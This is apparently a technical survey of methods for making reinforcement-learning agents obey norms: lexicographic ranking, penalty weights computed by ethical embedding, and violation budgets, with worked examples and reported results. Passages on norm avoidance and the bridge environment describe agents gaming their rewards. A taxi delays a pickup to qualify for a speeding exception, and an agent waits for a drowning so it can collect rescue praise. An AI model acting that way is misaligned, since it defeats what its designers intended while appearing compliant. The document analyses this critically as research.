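Suppose the delivery robot can turn right onto the road, which earns 5, or left towards the lawn. At the edge of the lawn it can cross, which earns 9 with one violation, or turn back and deliver late, which earns 3 with none. Turning left is not a violation and leaves a compliant route open, so both turns pass the norm filter. Without discounting, an ordinary update would give the left turn a value of 9, so the robot would turn left. The norm filter would then rule out crossing, and the robot would earn only 3. The restricted update gives the left turn a value of 3, so the robot turns right and earns 5.

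### What the convergence theorem requires

Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

1. The numbers of states and actions are finite.
2. All rewards stay within fixed bounds.
3. Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy is certain to reach a final state.
4. For each action in each state, the learning rates $\alpha_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.
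5. The tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest gap between the true Q-values of two actions:

$$0<\tau<\min_{i,\,s,\,a\neq a'}\left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a')\right|$$

The fourth condition requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often, including the forbidden ones. A robot that learned this way outdoors would have to keep driving over the lawn. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms aim for a safe policy at the end of training but do not guarantee safety during it, so an agent subject to serious norms would have to learn in simulation.

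The fifth condition is the hardest to meet. The designer can't check it beforehand because it depends on the true Q-values, which the agent is still trying to learn. If one route has an expected violation count of 0 and another has 0.01, a tolerance of 0.05 treats them as equal, and the task reward may then select the worse one. The formula also fails when two actions tie exactly, because the smallest gap is then zero and no tolerance satisfies the condition, but if no actions ever tie, the lower objectives never affect the choice. The proof works if the minimum includes only gaps above zero, which is presumably what Skalse and colleagues intended.

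They also prove a weaker result that holds for any positive tolerance, as long as the other four conditions hold. Let $\pi^*$ be a lexicographically optimal policy and $\pi_t$ the agent's policy at time $t$. For the two most important objectives, the shortfall in the long run is at most

$$J_i(\pi^*)-J_i(\pi_t)\le\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\qquad(i=1,2)$$

The denominator appears because the agent can lose $\tau$ at every step. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between an action with no risk of a violation and a higher-reward action with a 1% risk. With a tolerance of 0.01, the riskier action passes the norm filter every time. If the robot always takes it, the expected discounted number of violations is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 with a discount factor of 0.99, and 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9. A tolerance that seems negligible for a single decision can therefore be large over a whole task.

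The third objective has no such bound. A loose norm filter can let through an action that an exact filter would remove. If this action does slightly better on the second objective, the agent takes it, and that action's value on the third objective could be anything. The result is enough for one norm objective and one task, but if the designer ranks two norms above the task, it doesn't guarantee anything about how well the agent does the task.

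Skalse and colleagues expect that shrinking the tolerance very slowly would work in practice. If it shrinks faster than the estimates settle, the agent may permanently exclude an action that is really tied for best.

### Ranking objectives with policy gradients

Many reinforcement learners adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions by their Q-values. The policy depends on a set of parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and training changes these in whatever direction improves the objective. For these policy-gradient methods, Skalse and colleagues turn the ranking into a series of constrained problems. With one norm and one task, the agent first finds the best norm value it can, $k$. It then maximises the task value $J(\theta)$ while keeping the norm value $-N(\theta)$ no lower than $k-\tau$. The method combines both requirements in one formula, called a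 Lagrangian:

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=J(\theta)+\lambda\left(-N(\theta)-k+\tau\right)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is an adjustable penalty weight. It rises while the agent violates the norm more than the constraint allows, and falls towards zero when the agent violates it less.

Solving these problems one after another could be slow, so the method works on all of them at once, with step sizes that shrink at different rates. The norm updates use the largest steps, the multiplier updates use smaller ones, and the task updates use the smallest. By the time the task updates have noticeably changed the policy, the norm updates have settled.

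The combined update is a weighted sum of the two objectives. If $\beta_1$ is the step size for the norm and $\beta_2$ the step size for the task, the effective penalty weight is

$$w_t=\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}+\lambda$$

The ratio $\beta_1/\beta_2$ grows without limit, so the penalty weight does too, but it can grow slowly. For example, step sizes of $t^{-0.6}$ and $t^{-0.9}$ would satisfy the requirements, and their ratio is about 8 after a thousand steps and 63 after a million. This version of strict ranking therefore still has an exchange rate between the norm and the task reward at any moment in training, though nobody has to choose it and it keeps moving in the norm's favour.

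The guarantee depends on the underlying algorithm. If that algorithm finds a local or global optimum for a single reward, the ranked version finds the same kind of optimum in the lexicographic sense, up to an error that depends on how well the policy and value estimates can represent the right answer. Skalse and colleagues show that their ranked version of A2C reaches a local optimum under certain conditions. Their ranked version of PPO reaches a global optimum with two-layer neural networks, and the error vanishes as the networks become infinitely wide. A local optimum is a weak guarantee for a norm, because the agent may settle on a policy that still violates the norm and that no small change can improve, even if a very different policy would have no violations.

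### Results in three simulated environments

Skalse and colleagues first tested how learning time depends on the number of objectives. In randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives. They then compared three ranked learners (a Q-learner with a neural network and the ranked versions of A2C and PPO) with three methods that maximise reward subject to constraints. They ran each method ten times in each environment.

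In CartSafe, a cart balances a pole. The learner gets more reward the higher the pole is and incurs a cost whenever the cart leaves a safe region. All three ranked learners became fairly safe, as did two of the rivals, RCPO and AproPO. The ranked Q-learner earned the most reward of these five, about as much as ordinary learners that ignored the cost, but it sometimes left the safe region. The ranked A2C and PPO were good at staying inside it but earned less. According to Skalse and colleagues, the environment allows a policy that earns high reward and never leaves the safe region, so none of the learners reliably found the best policy under the ranking. When they varied the Q-learner's tolerance from 0 to 1, its performance changed fairly gradually.

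In GridNav, the agent crosses a large grid to reach a goal and incurs a safety penalty for entering unsafe squares. At each step there is a 10% chance that it moves in a random direction. The ranked Q-learner was the safest of all the methods but earned no reward, because it mostly stayed around its starting square. Like Neufeld's ranking agent in the larger Pac-Man maze, it had apparently learned that staying put carries the least risk. The ranked A2C and PPO, both policy-gradient learners, earned the most reward, with a safety record similar to that of two rivals. By the standard of a strict ranking, the Q-learner succeeded and A2C and PPO failed, because the Q-learner showed that a lower penalty was possible.

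In the Intersection environment, a car drives through dense traffic, earning a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and incurring a cost of 1 for each collision. Every method had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random, but the learners still increased their reward, and the ranked A2C and RCPO earned the most of the six. Skalse and colleagues say that the ranked algorithms "fail gracefully" because they go on to improve the second objective when the first is too difficult. This is worrying when the first objective is a norm against collisions. A ranking only compares policies and sets no minimum standard, so an agent that can't learn to avoid collisions will still learn to drive to its destination. A designer who wants the car to stay parked in that case has to add a separate rule.

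The comparison with rival methods is also uneven, as Skalse and colleagues partly acknowledge. In GridNav, for example, RCPO's limit allowed an expected cost of up to 5, while the ranked learners had to minimise it. Because the rival methods were solving a somewhat different problem, a difference in cost or reward does not show which method learns better.

### Continuous actions

The filter in lexicographic Q-learning compares every available action, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. A robot arm, for example, can move each joint by any amount within a range. For this case, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, build the filter into the Q-values themselves. For each objective $i$ above the lowest, an indicator $c_i(s,a)$ is 1 if the action comes within a margin $\varepsilon_i$ of the best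 value on that objective, and 0 otherwise. The combined Q-value for $n$ objectives is

$$Q_{\succ}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\ln c_i(s,a)+Q_n(s,a)$$

The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is treated as minus infinity. An action that passes every filter therefore keeps its value on the lowest objective, and an action that fails any filter gets a value of minus infinity.

The agent chooses at random among the permitted actions, with probability proportional to $\exp Q_n(s,a)$. To find permitted actions, it draws candidates from the policies it has already learned for the higher objectives, where such actions are common, and rejects those that fail a filter. The method builds on soft Q-learning, which gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. This helps it find many near-optimal actions for the higher objectives, which leaves more options for the lower ones. Rietz and colleagues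 prove convergence for problems small enough to store the Q-values in a table. In continuous problems, neural networks only approximate the solution.

In one test by Rietz and colleagues, the agent was a simulated point that had to reach a goal at the top of a plane without hitting an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. They trained the two objectives separately and then combined them without further training. The agent never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck inside the arch. Its Q-values for reaching the goal came from training without the obstacle rule, so they overestimated the value of heading straight up. After further training with the filter in place, the agent learned to move out of the arch and around it, even when it used only data recorded during the earlier training.

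Rietz and colleagues compared the new method with five baselines. Three of these, like the new method, first learned to avoid the obstacle almost optimally, while the other two learned both objectives together. Only the new method avoided all collisions while learning to reach the goal. It earned less on the second objective than some baselines, which took shortcuts through the obstacle. In a second test, a simulated robot arm with nine action dimensions had to reach a target without entering a forbidden volume. The new method moved the arm around the volume, while a baseline that summed the Q-values moved it straight through. The comparisons did not include the policy-gradient algorithms of Skalse and colleagues, which Rietz and colleagues describe as limited to discrete settings.

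The agent respects the ranking while it learns the lower objectives, but it has to learn the highest one without restrictions, so it may collide with things during that stage. The designer also has to choose each margin $\varepsilon_i$ by hand. Rietz and colleagues recommend examining the Q-values in important states and setting the margin to exclude unwanted actions. This requires someone to recognise those states and actions, which is harder in a large environment.

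### Agents that keep norms from applying

Even a perfect ranking only minimises what the designer counts as a violation. Many norms have exceptions, and an agent that can bring about an exception can do what the norm forbids without committing a counted violation. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to adopting a dog to be allowed outside during a Covid lockdown.

He came across the problem while testing π-NoCCHIO, a system in which several stakeholders provide arguments about when each norm applies. For the self-driving taxi, the police forbid stopping on the road, the taxi company argues that taxis are exempt, and the police reply that the exemption lapses if there is a parking space nearby. A program works out which arguments stand in the current situation. If the norm applies and the taxi has broken it, the norm reward is −1.

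The taxi then chooses its actions by one of two rules. The first is an exact lexicographic filter on the norm and the task. The second allows a slack of $\delta$ on the norm.

Alcaraz trained taxis with each rule for two million steps on a 10-by-10 grid. In the basic version, the taxi learned to deliver its passenger without violations and earned a reward of 77, out of the 79 possible that way. In another version, the taxi could save time by crossing a square of pavement. It stayed on the road under the exact rule (Alcaraz writes "pavement" here, evidently by mistake), but with a slack of 1 it took the shortcut and committed one violation.

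Norm avoidance appeared in a version where waiting before the pickup did not reduce the reward. The speed limit had an exception for a taxi that was running late, which the program defined as having a passenger on board in the evening. The taxi learned to wait until evening to collect its passenger so that it could drive fast, and it earned the maximum of 140.5 points without violating the norm. Neither selection rule prevents this, because both compare violation counts and the taxi committed no violations. A larger penalty for violations would not prevent it either. A strict ranking may even make avoidance more attractive, since an exception becomes the only way to collect a reward that the taxi could not otherwise earn without breaking the norm.

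To address this, Alcaraz adds more objectives to the ranking. The agent also learns when an exception to a norm applies and whether its own actions helped bring the exception about. He holds the agent responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. He then compares three rankings in six small, deterministic cases. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late, so it can gain by waiting at a stop for more passengers and then speeding. The table lists the objectives in order of priority.

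| Ranking | Objectives | Cases with the desired behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Task reward | 1 of 6 |
| Three objectives | Avoid violations; do not exploit exceptions the agent caused; task reward | 4 of 6 |
| Five objectives | As above, but before task reward: reach goals, then comply even where an exception applies | 5 of 6 |
| Five objectives with an excuse | As above, but the agent may use an exception it caused while properly pursuing another goal | 6 of 6 |

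The excuse matters when an agent has a good reason for an action that also triggers an exception. In one example, a household's energy controller may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than its ideal share from a common pool. Alcaraz thinks the controller should be free to buy if it took less to leave some for the neighbours, but not if it took less only to qualify for the purchase.

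Alcaraz designed the six cases to cover the situations in his own definition of norm avoidance, so a perfect score is mainly evidence that the last ranking implements that definition. The longer rankings also require the designer to label the agent's goals, and the bound that Skalse and colleagues proved covers only the top two objectives.

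## Finding a penalty large enough to guarantee compliance

A strict ranking needs its own learning algorithm, but another approach keeps an ordinary learner and changes only its reward. If the penalty weight is large enough, the best policy for an agent that maximises task reward minus penalties will be norm-optimal. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Manel Rodriguez-Soto, Maite Lopez-Sanchez and Juan A. Rodriguez-Aguilar prove that such a weight exists and give an algorithm that calculates one without trial and error. They call this step ethical embedding, because it builds the norms into the environment where the agent learns.

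### The case for ethical embedding

With ethical embedding, the designer does the difficult work once, before training. This produces an ordinary MDP with a single reward, so any standard algorithm can learn in it, and existing results about that algorithm still hold. For example, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under well-known conditions, so if every optimal policy in the new MDP is norm-optimal, unmodified Q-learning converges to a norm-optimal policy under those conditions.

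When the penalties are built into the environment's reward, the person who trains the agent doesn't need to know anything about the norms. This is useful when different people build the environment and the agent. For example, a city could run a simulator for delivery robots, include the penalties in its reward, and let each company train there with the software it already uses. Ranking the norms strictly above the task reward would require every company to adopt a learning algorithm that handles ranked objectives.

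The weight needed still depends on the scale of the task reward. But the algorithm takes the task rewards as input, so the weight it returns is large enough for them. If the rewards change, the designer has to run the algorithm again.

### The existence theorem

An ethical multi-objective MDP has three rewards. $R_0$ is the task reward. $R_N$ is zero or negative and penalises violations. $R_E$ is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy actions, such as picking up litter. Rodriguez-Soto and co-authors keep $R_N$ and $R_E$ separate so that an agent can't offset violations with praiseworthy actions.

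They call a policy ethical if it has the highest possible value on both ethical rewards:

$$V_N^{\pi}=\max_{\pi'}V_N^{\pi'}\quad\text{and}\quad V_E^{\pi}=\max_{\pi'}V_E^{\pi'}$$

A norm-optimal policy has the highest task value of all ethical policies. An ethical embedding is a choice of positive weights for which every optimal policy under the combined reward is norm-optimal. The definition covers every optimal policy because a learner may settle on any of those that tie for the highest score.

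The theorem states that if at least one ethical policy exists, there is a weight $w>0$ such that every optimal policy for the reward

$$R_0+w\,(R_N+R_E)$$

is norm-optimal. One weight is therefore enough for both ethical rewards.

The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that an unethical policy is optimal for some weight. Its total ethical value is lower than that of an ethical policy, so raising the weight costs it more. At some finite weight it falls behind.
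2. A finite MDP has a finite number of deterministic policies, so one of the unethical ones needs the largest weight before it falls behind. Above that weight, no unethical policy is optimal. Some policy must be optimal, so it is an ethical one. Ethical policies all have the same ethical value, so the task reward decides between them.

The proof assumes that the sets of states and actions are finite, that policies use the same rule at every time step, and that an ethical policy exists. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* describes an ethical policy as one that follows all the norms, but the formal definition requires only the best attainable values. If violations are the only ethical objective, as in Neufeld's version, an ethical policy always exists in a finite MDP with discounting, because some policy has the highest norm value from every state.

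The condition can fail when praise and compliance conflict. Suppose the delivery robot can help two people, earning a praise reward of 1 for each, but only if it crosses the lawn, which incurs a penalty of 1. No policy maximizes both rewards, so the theorem doesn't apply. Crossing has a total ethical value of 2 − 1 = 1, compared with 0 for staying on the road, so a large weight would make the robot cross the lawn. Separating the two rewards doesn't prevent this violation because both are multiplied by the same weight.

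### The smallest sufficient weight

The theorem says that some weight is large enough, and a short calculation shows how large. Take violations as the only ethical objective, and let $\pi^*$ be a norm-optimal policy. A rival policy $\pi$ with more violations scores lower than $\pi^*$ under this condition:

$$J(\pi^*)-w\,N(\pi^*)>J(\pi)-w\,N(\pi)\iff w>\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)}{N(\pi)-N(\pi^*)}$$

The fraction is the extra task reward the rival earns for each extra violation. The weight has to exceed this fraction for every rival, so it has to exceed the largest one:

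$$w^*=\max_{\pi:\,N(\pi)>N(\pi^*)}\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)}{N(\pi)-N(\pi^*)}$$

For the delivery robot, crossing the lawn is the only alternative with more violations than the long route, so $w^*=(9-5)/(1-0)=4$. At a weight of exactly 4, both routes score 5, so the weight must be above 4. If the reward per parcel doubles, this threshold rises to $(18-10)/1=8$.

The rival policy with the most extra reward per violation determines the weight, and it isn't always the one with the most reward. If another policy crossed three lawns and earned 14, its extra reward per violation would be (14 − 5)/3 = 3, so a weight just above 4 would still be enough.

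The denominator can be much smaller than 1, so the size of the rewards alone is a poor guide to the weight needed. If a shortcut earns 4 more than the long route and has a 1% chance of causing a violation, the weight has to exceed 4/0.01 = 400. Discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain violation 22 steps away counts as about 0.098, so deterring a policy that earns 4 more now and commits that violation later requires a weight of about 41.

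The weight needed also depends on where the agent starts. Suppose the robot has strayed to the edge of the lawn, where crossing earns 9 with one violation and turning back earns 3 with none. The weight must then exceed (9 − 3)/1 = 6. With a weight of 5, a robot at the depot correctly takes the road, but one at the edge of the lawn crosses, because crossing scores 4 and turning back scores 3. Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors require the inequality to hold in every state, so their algorithm would look for a weight above 6.

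### Convex hull value iteration

The formula requires comparing every rival policy, but even small problems have too many to list. An MDP with 20 states and four actions in each has about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies. The embedding algorithm compares only policies on the convex hull. A policy that is not on the hull isn't optimal for any weight, so it can't affect the answer.

To compute the hull, the algorithm adapts a method that Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration is a planning method that stores one number for each state and repeatedly updates it to the value of the best action:

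$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. Convex hull value iteration stores a set of value lists for each state, with one number per objective in each list. It updates the set as follows:

1. For each action, it discounts the lists of the next state and adds the rewards for the action. If the action can lead to several states, it averages one list from each, weighted by probability, for every possible combination.
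2. It pools the lists from all the actions.
3. It drops every list that is not best for any choice of weights.
4. It repeats these steps for all states until the sets stop changing.

For the delivery robot without discounting, each list has the form (task reward, violations). At the edge of the lawn, the set contains (9, 1) for crossing and (3, 0) for turning back. At the depot, turning right gives (5, 0), turning left gives (9, 1) and (3, 0), and staying gives (0, 0). The lists (3, 0) and (0, 0) are never best at the depot, since (5, 0) has the same violation count and more reward. The depot's set therefore contains only (5, 0) and (9, 1).

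The embedding algorithm then picks the policy with the highest total ethical value in every state. For the robot, this policy turns right at the depot and turns back at the edge of the lawn. Each rival policy gives one inequality for each state, with $w$ as the only unknown. These inequalities require $w>4$ at the depot and $w>6$ at the edge of the lawn, so the designer chooses a value slightly above 6, such as 6.1. The output is an MDP whose single reward is the task reward minus 6.1 for each violation.

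Computing the convex hull takes most of the time. According to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, convex hull value iteration takes on the order of $n\log n$ times as long as ordinary value iteration, where $n$ is the number of policies on the hull. The embedding algorithm saves time by considering only weights of the form $(1,w,w)$, which usually leaves fewer policies on the hull. But the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so $n$ can still be very large.

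The method also needs a complete model of the environment, including every transition probability. The hull already contains the norm-optimal policy, so a designer who controls the agent could install that policy and skip training. The strongest reason to pass on a reward instead of a policy is that somebody else will train the agent, as in the example of the city's simulator.

### The public civility game

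Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors tested the algorithm in a small grid world called the public civility game. Two agents walk to their destinations, and a piece of garbage blocks the left agent's path. The left agent can throw the garbage at the other agent, push it out of the way harmlessly, or take it to a bin. The right agent's behaviour is fixed.

The learning agent receives a task reward of 20 at its destination and −1 everywhere else. It gets a penalty of −10 for throwing the garbage at the other agent and a praise reward of 10 for putting it in the bin. The partial convex hull contains three policies. The last column shows each policy's combined score with the weight the algorithm returned, 0.71.

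| Policy | Task value | Norm value | Praise value | Optimal for weights | Score at 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 0 to 0.24 | −2.43 |
| Move it aside harmlessly | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 | 2.27 |
| Take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 | 2.294 |

The praise value is 2.4 rather than 10 because a reward of 10 that arrives four steps later is worth 2.4 at a discount factor of 0.7.

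The smallest sufficient weight follows from the same formula as before, with ethical value in place of violations. Compared with using the bin, moving the garbage aside gains 1.68 in task value and loses 2.4 in ethical value, which gives a weight of 1.68/2.4 = 0.7. Throwing it gains 4.08 and loses 12.4, which gives a weight of about 0.33. The weight of 0.7 is therefore due entirely to the praise reward. If the designer only wanted to stop the agent from hurting anyone, any weight above 0.24 would be enough.

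With a weight of 0.71, an agent trained with ordinary Q-learning learned to take the garbage to the bin on the way to its destination. This confirms that the method works in a tiny world with a known model. It doesn't show how well a calculated weight works in a larger world, and the paper leaves more complex environments to future work.

### Minimal and larger weights

Any weight above the smallest sufficient one also satisfies the theorem, so a designer might skip the calculation and set the penalty to a million. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, explains that the minimal weight is meant to interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible.

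A large penalty could plausibly interfere with learning by making value estimates noisier. Suppose a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 is estimating the value of an action that has a 1% chance of causing a violation. The estimate drops after each violation and then slowly recovers. With a penalty weight of 5, these fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 0.11. With a weight of 1,000, the standard deviation is about 23, which would hide a difference of a few points in task reward. A lower learning rate reduces the noise, but it also slows learning.

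The claim that large penalties slow or destabilise learning is reasonable, but the experiments don't test it directly. In the civility game, Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors report training with a weight of 0.71 but none larger. The most suggestive result comes from Neufeld's larger Pac-Man maze, where the ranking agent never moved and the agent with a finite weight kept playing. A strict ranking behaves like an infinite weight, but the difference reflects which policy each agent preferred as well as how it learned.

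A weight that is only just large enough has a problem of its own. In the civility game, using the bin scores 2.294 and moving the garbage aside scores 2.27, so an error of about 1% in the estimated values could lead the agent to ignore the bin. More generally, suppose training stops at a policy $\pi$ whose combined score is within $\eta$ of the best possible:

$$J(\pi)-w\,N(\pi)\ge J(\pi^*)-w\,N(\pi^*)-\eta$$

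By the definition of $w^*$, the extra task reward $J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)$ is at most $w^*$ times the number of extra violations. Substituting this gives a limit on the extra violations for any $w>w^*$:

$$N(\pi)-N(\pi^*)\le\frac{\eta}{w-w^*}$$

For the robot at the depot, with a weight of 4.01 and an error of 0.05, the limit is five extra violations. This gives no protection, because crossing the lawn scores only 0.01 less than taking the road. With a weight of 5, the limit falls to 0.05 extra violations. The smallest sufficient weight is safe only for a learner that finds the exact optimum, so an imperfect learner needs a substantial margin. The noise from accidental violations is a reason not to make that margin enormous.

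### A test with deep Q-learning

Dargasz tested the method with a neural network in place of a table of Q-values. In the simulation, the agent has to deliver a package across a river by a narrow bridge. One person walks back and forth over the bridge, and if the agent collides with them, it pushes them into the water. Another person wanders along the shore and may fall in at a dangerous spot. The agent receives a task reward for delivery, a penalty for pushing someone off the bridge and a praise reward for rescuing people from the water.

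The algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 when it considered only the normal starting state, and 3.56 when it considered all states. The increase came from a state where the agent is about to reach its delivery point but has to turn back to rescue people. As with the robot at the edge of the lawn, a weight that works from the normal starting state may be far too small elsewhere.

Dargasz trained the agent for 30,000 episodes from random positions with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the 3.56 that the algorithm required. In 1,000 test episodes, somebody ended up in the water 874 times. The agent earned all 874 rescue rewards, pushed nobody off the bridge and made all 1,000 deliveries. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't test the guarantee, because the weight was below the calculated minimum for some states. If the test episodes began at the normal starting state, a weight of 3.45 was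 far more than enough.

For comparison, Dargasz built an agent that derives its obligations from explicit reasons and had learned to put rescuing a drowning person ahead of not pushing someone off the bridge. In 1,000 test episodes, it pushed someone off 44 times and rescued people in all 631 episodes where somebody was in the water. The reason-based agent applied its fixed priority as soon as the two obligations conflicted. The agent with the embedded reward had learned to meet both, because its reward covered the whole episode and it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time.

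The difference between 874 and 631 reflects less well on the embedded agent, which had learned where the person on the shore would fall in and waited there for the accident before delivering the package. The other agent often finished its delivery before anyone fell. The embedded agent's reward is no higher for an episode without an accident than for one with an accident and a rescue. The agent would lose praise by fencing off the dangerous spot, if it were able to. A large enough weight guarantees that the agent puts the ethical reward first, including any mistakes the designer made when writing it.

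In another version of the environment, with a weight of 2.39, the agent walked around its delivery point when somebody needed rescuing. Reaching that point ended the episode, so delivering first would have meant missing the praise reward. This behavior was correct for the MDP, but Dargasz points out that it would be undesirable in a real robot, which could deliver the package and carry on.

### When the guarantee no longer applies

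The bridge environment had too many states to list by hand, so Dargasz collected them by repeatedly placing the agent and the people at random and then taking random actions. The resulting weight is reliable only if this sample includes the states that determine it. A missed state could require a larger weight, just as the state next to the delivery point raised the required weight from 0.53 to 3.56. Changing the environment can also change the weight, so the designer may have to recalculate it and retrain the agent after moving a single hazard.

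Dargasz adds that the method is fundamentally unsuited to environments with random outcomes, because it assumes that each action leads to only one next state. This claim seems too strong. The existence theorem doesn't require that assumption, and convex hull value iteration can average over several next states if the designer knows their probabilities. But estimating those probabilities from samples would weaken the guarantee, and Dargasz found the computation demanding even without randomness.

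Even with an exact model, the theorem covers only optimal policies, and training may stop before the agent reaches one. This probably explains why the weighted agent in Neufeld's small Pac-Man maze still ate some ghosts. The weight is unlikely to be the reason, because the ranking agent learned the same policy. Training length also mattered for Schiehl's table-based ranked agent, which ate far fewer ghosts after 19,000 training games than after 9,000.

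Deep learning makes this gap harder to close. The theorem still applies to the MDP, whatever kind of agent learns in it, but a deep Q-network has no general guarantee of finding an optimal policy. The limit on extra violations doesn't help without a known bound on how far the policy's score is from the best score, so a designer who lacks that bound can only test the trained agent.

With several learning agents, the best policy for each also depends on what the others do. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) extend embedding to this case in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*. They define a family of ethical multi-objective Markov games, in which each agent has its own objective alongside the ethical one, and claim to guarantee that the agents learn to behave ethically together. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have since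 extended the theory to a single agent with several moral values.

A penalty weight calculated for one agent may fail in a group. In the delivery robot example, suppose other robots crowd onto the road and slow the long route so much that it earns 2 instead of 5. Crossing the lawn now gains 7 for one violation, so a weight of 5 or 6 is no longer enough. The designer therefore has to calculate the weight for a particular pattern of joint behaviour, and a robot that departs from that pattern can give the others a reason to break the norm too.

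## Priority that allows limited trade-offs

A strict ranking and a large enough penalty are both meant to produce the norm-optimal policy, but that policy can be a poor choice when every option carries some risk. Suppose the delivery robot can take either of two roads. On the first, it commits 10 violations in every 1,000 deliveries and earns 1 point per delivery. On the second, it commits 11 violations and earns 9 points per delivery. Under a strict ranking, the robot takes the first road and gives up 8,000 points of task reward over 1,000 deliveries to prevent one violation.

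Supporters of a softer priority agree that norms should usually prevail, but they would accept slightly more violations of a norm in return for a large gain in task reward or in compliance with another norm. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, point out that an agent under a strict ranking may neglect its lesser norms as well as its task, because it can nearly always make a violation of the top norm a little less likely. For example, a car whose top norm is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage. The three authors would accept slightly more violations of the top norm if violations of a lower norm then fell sharply.

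### Violation budgets

A designer who wants to allow a few violations can set a limit on them. In a constrained MDP, the agent looks for the policy with the highest task reward among those that stay within a violation budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad N(\pi)\le d$$

The budget is an absolute number, whereas slack is an allowance measured from the lowest violation count the agent can reach.

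In the original example, the long route earns 5 with no violations and crossing the lawn earns 9 with one. With a budget of 0.5, the best policy is to toss a coin before each delivery and cross the lawn on heads, which averages 0.5 violations and a reward of 7. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, if some policy satisfies all $M$ constraints, there is an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy with no randomness. With a single budget, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state.

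If the designer knows the transition probabilities, linear programming can find the policy. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) uses a program whose unknowns are the discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The task reward and the violation count are both weighted sums of these numbers, so the budget adds one linear constraint.

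The budget limits the average number of violations over many runs. Under the coin-toss policy, each delivery has either no violation or one, and an unlucky week could have a violation every day. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) contrasts such limits with chance constraints, which bound the probability of an undesirable event.

### How Lagrange multipliers enforce a budget

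An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can learn with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the adjustable penalty weight that Skalse and colleagues also use. It alternates between two steps. First it looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\left(N(\pi)-d\right)$$

Then it changes the multiplier by a step size $\eta$ times the amount by which the policy exceeded the budget:

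$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(N(\pi)-d)\right)$$

For the robot with a budget of 0.5 and a step size of 0.6, the multiplier starts at 0 and the robot crosses the lawn. Each round of crossing raises the multiplier by 0.3. At 4.2, crossing scores less than taking the road, so the robot takes the road and the multiplier falls to 3.9. The robot then crosses again, and the two policies alternate forever. Over many rounds, the robot averages half a violation per delivery, as the budget requires, but whenever training stops, its final policy is either to always cross or to never cross.

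Researchers describe this method's guarantee in different ways. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) presents it as certain to converge to the optimal policy with unlimited data, because constrained MDPs have no duality gap. With the right multiplier, then, the highest attainable score equals the best reward within the budget. For the robot, the right multiplier is 4, and the score is 5 − 4(0 − 0.5) = 7 for the road and 9 − 4(1 − 0.5) = 7 for the lawn. Both match the best reward, but so does the score of every mix of the two routes, so the multiplier doesn't determine that the robot should toss a fair coin.

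*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general problem. In its example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in region A, at least a third in region B, and as much of the rest as possible in region C. No fixed weights single out the right policy. With most weights, the agent stays in one region forever or spends half its time in C, and with the only remaining weights, every policy scores the same. The paper's method makes the weights (the Lagrange multipliers) part of the agent's state and keeps updating them after training. The paper proves that the agent then meets every constraint in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward.

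This works well for dividing time between regions but is strange for a norm. The multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements over time, so each compliant delivery lowers it and brings the next lawn crossing closer. A neighbour might reasonably object that a week of good behaviour does not entitle the robot to cross the lawn.

### Loose, exact and unattainable budgets

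How far the result differs from a lexicographic optimum depends on the size of the budget. If the budget is loose, the agent has reason to keep using it as long as a violation brings any extra reward. With a budget of 1, the robot would cross the lawn even if crossing earned 5.01 and the road earned 5. A penalty weight of 1 would prevent that crossing. But unlike a penalty weight, a budget doesn't depend on the scale of the task reward.

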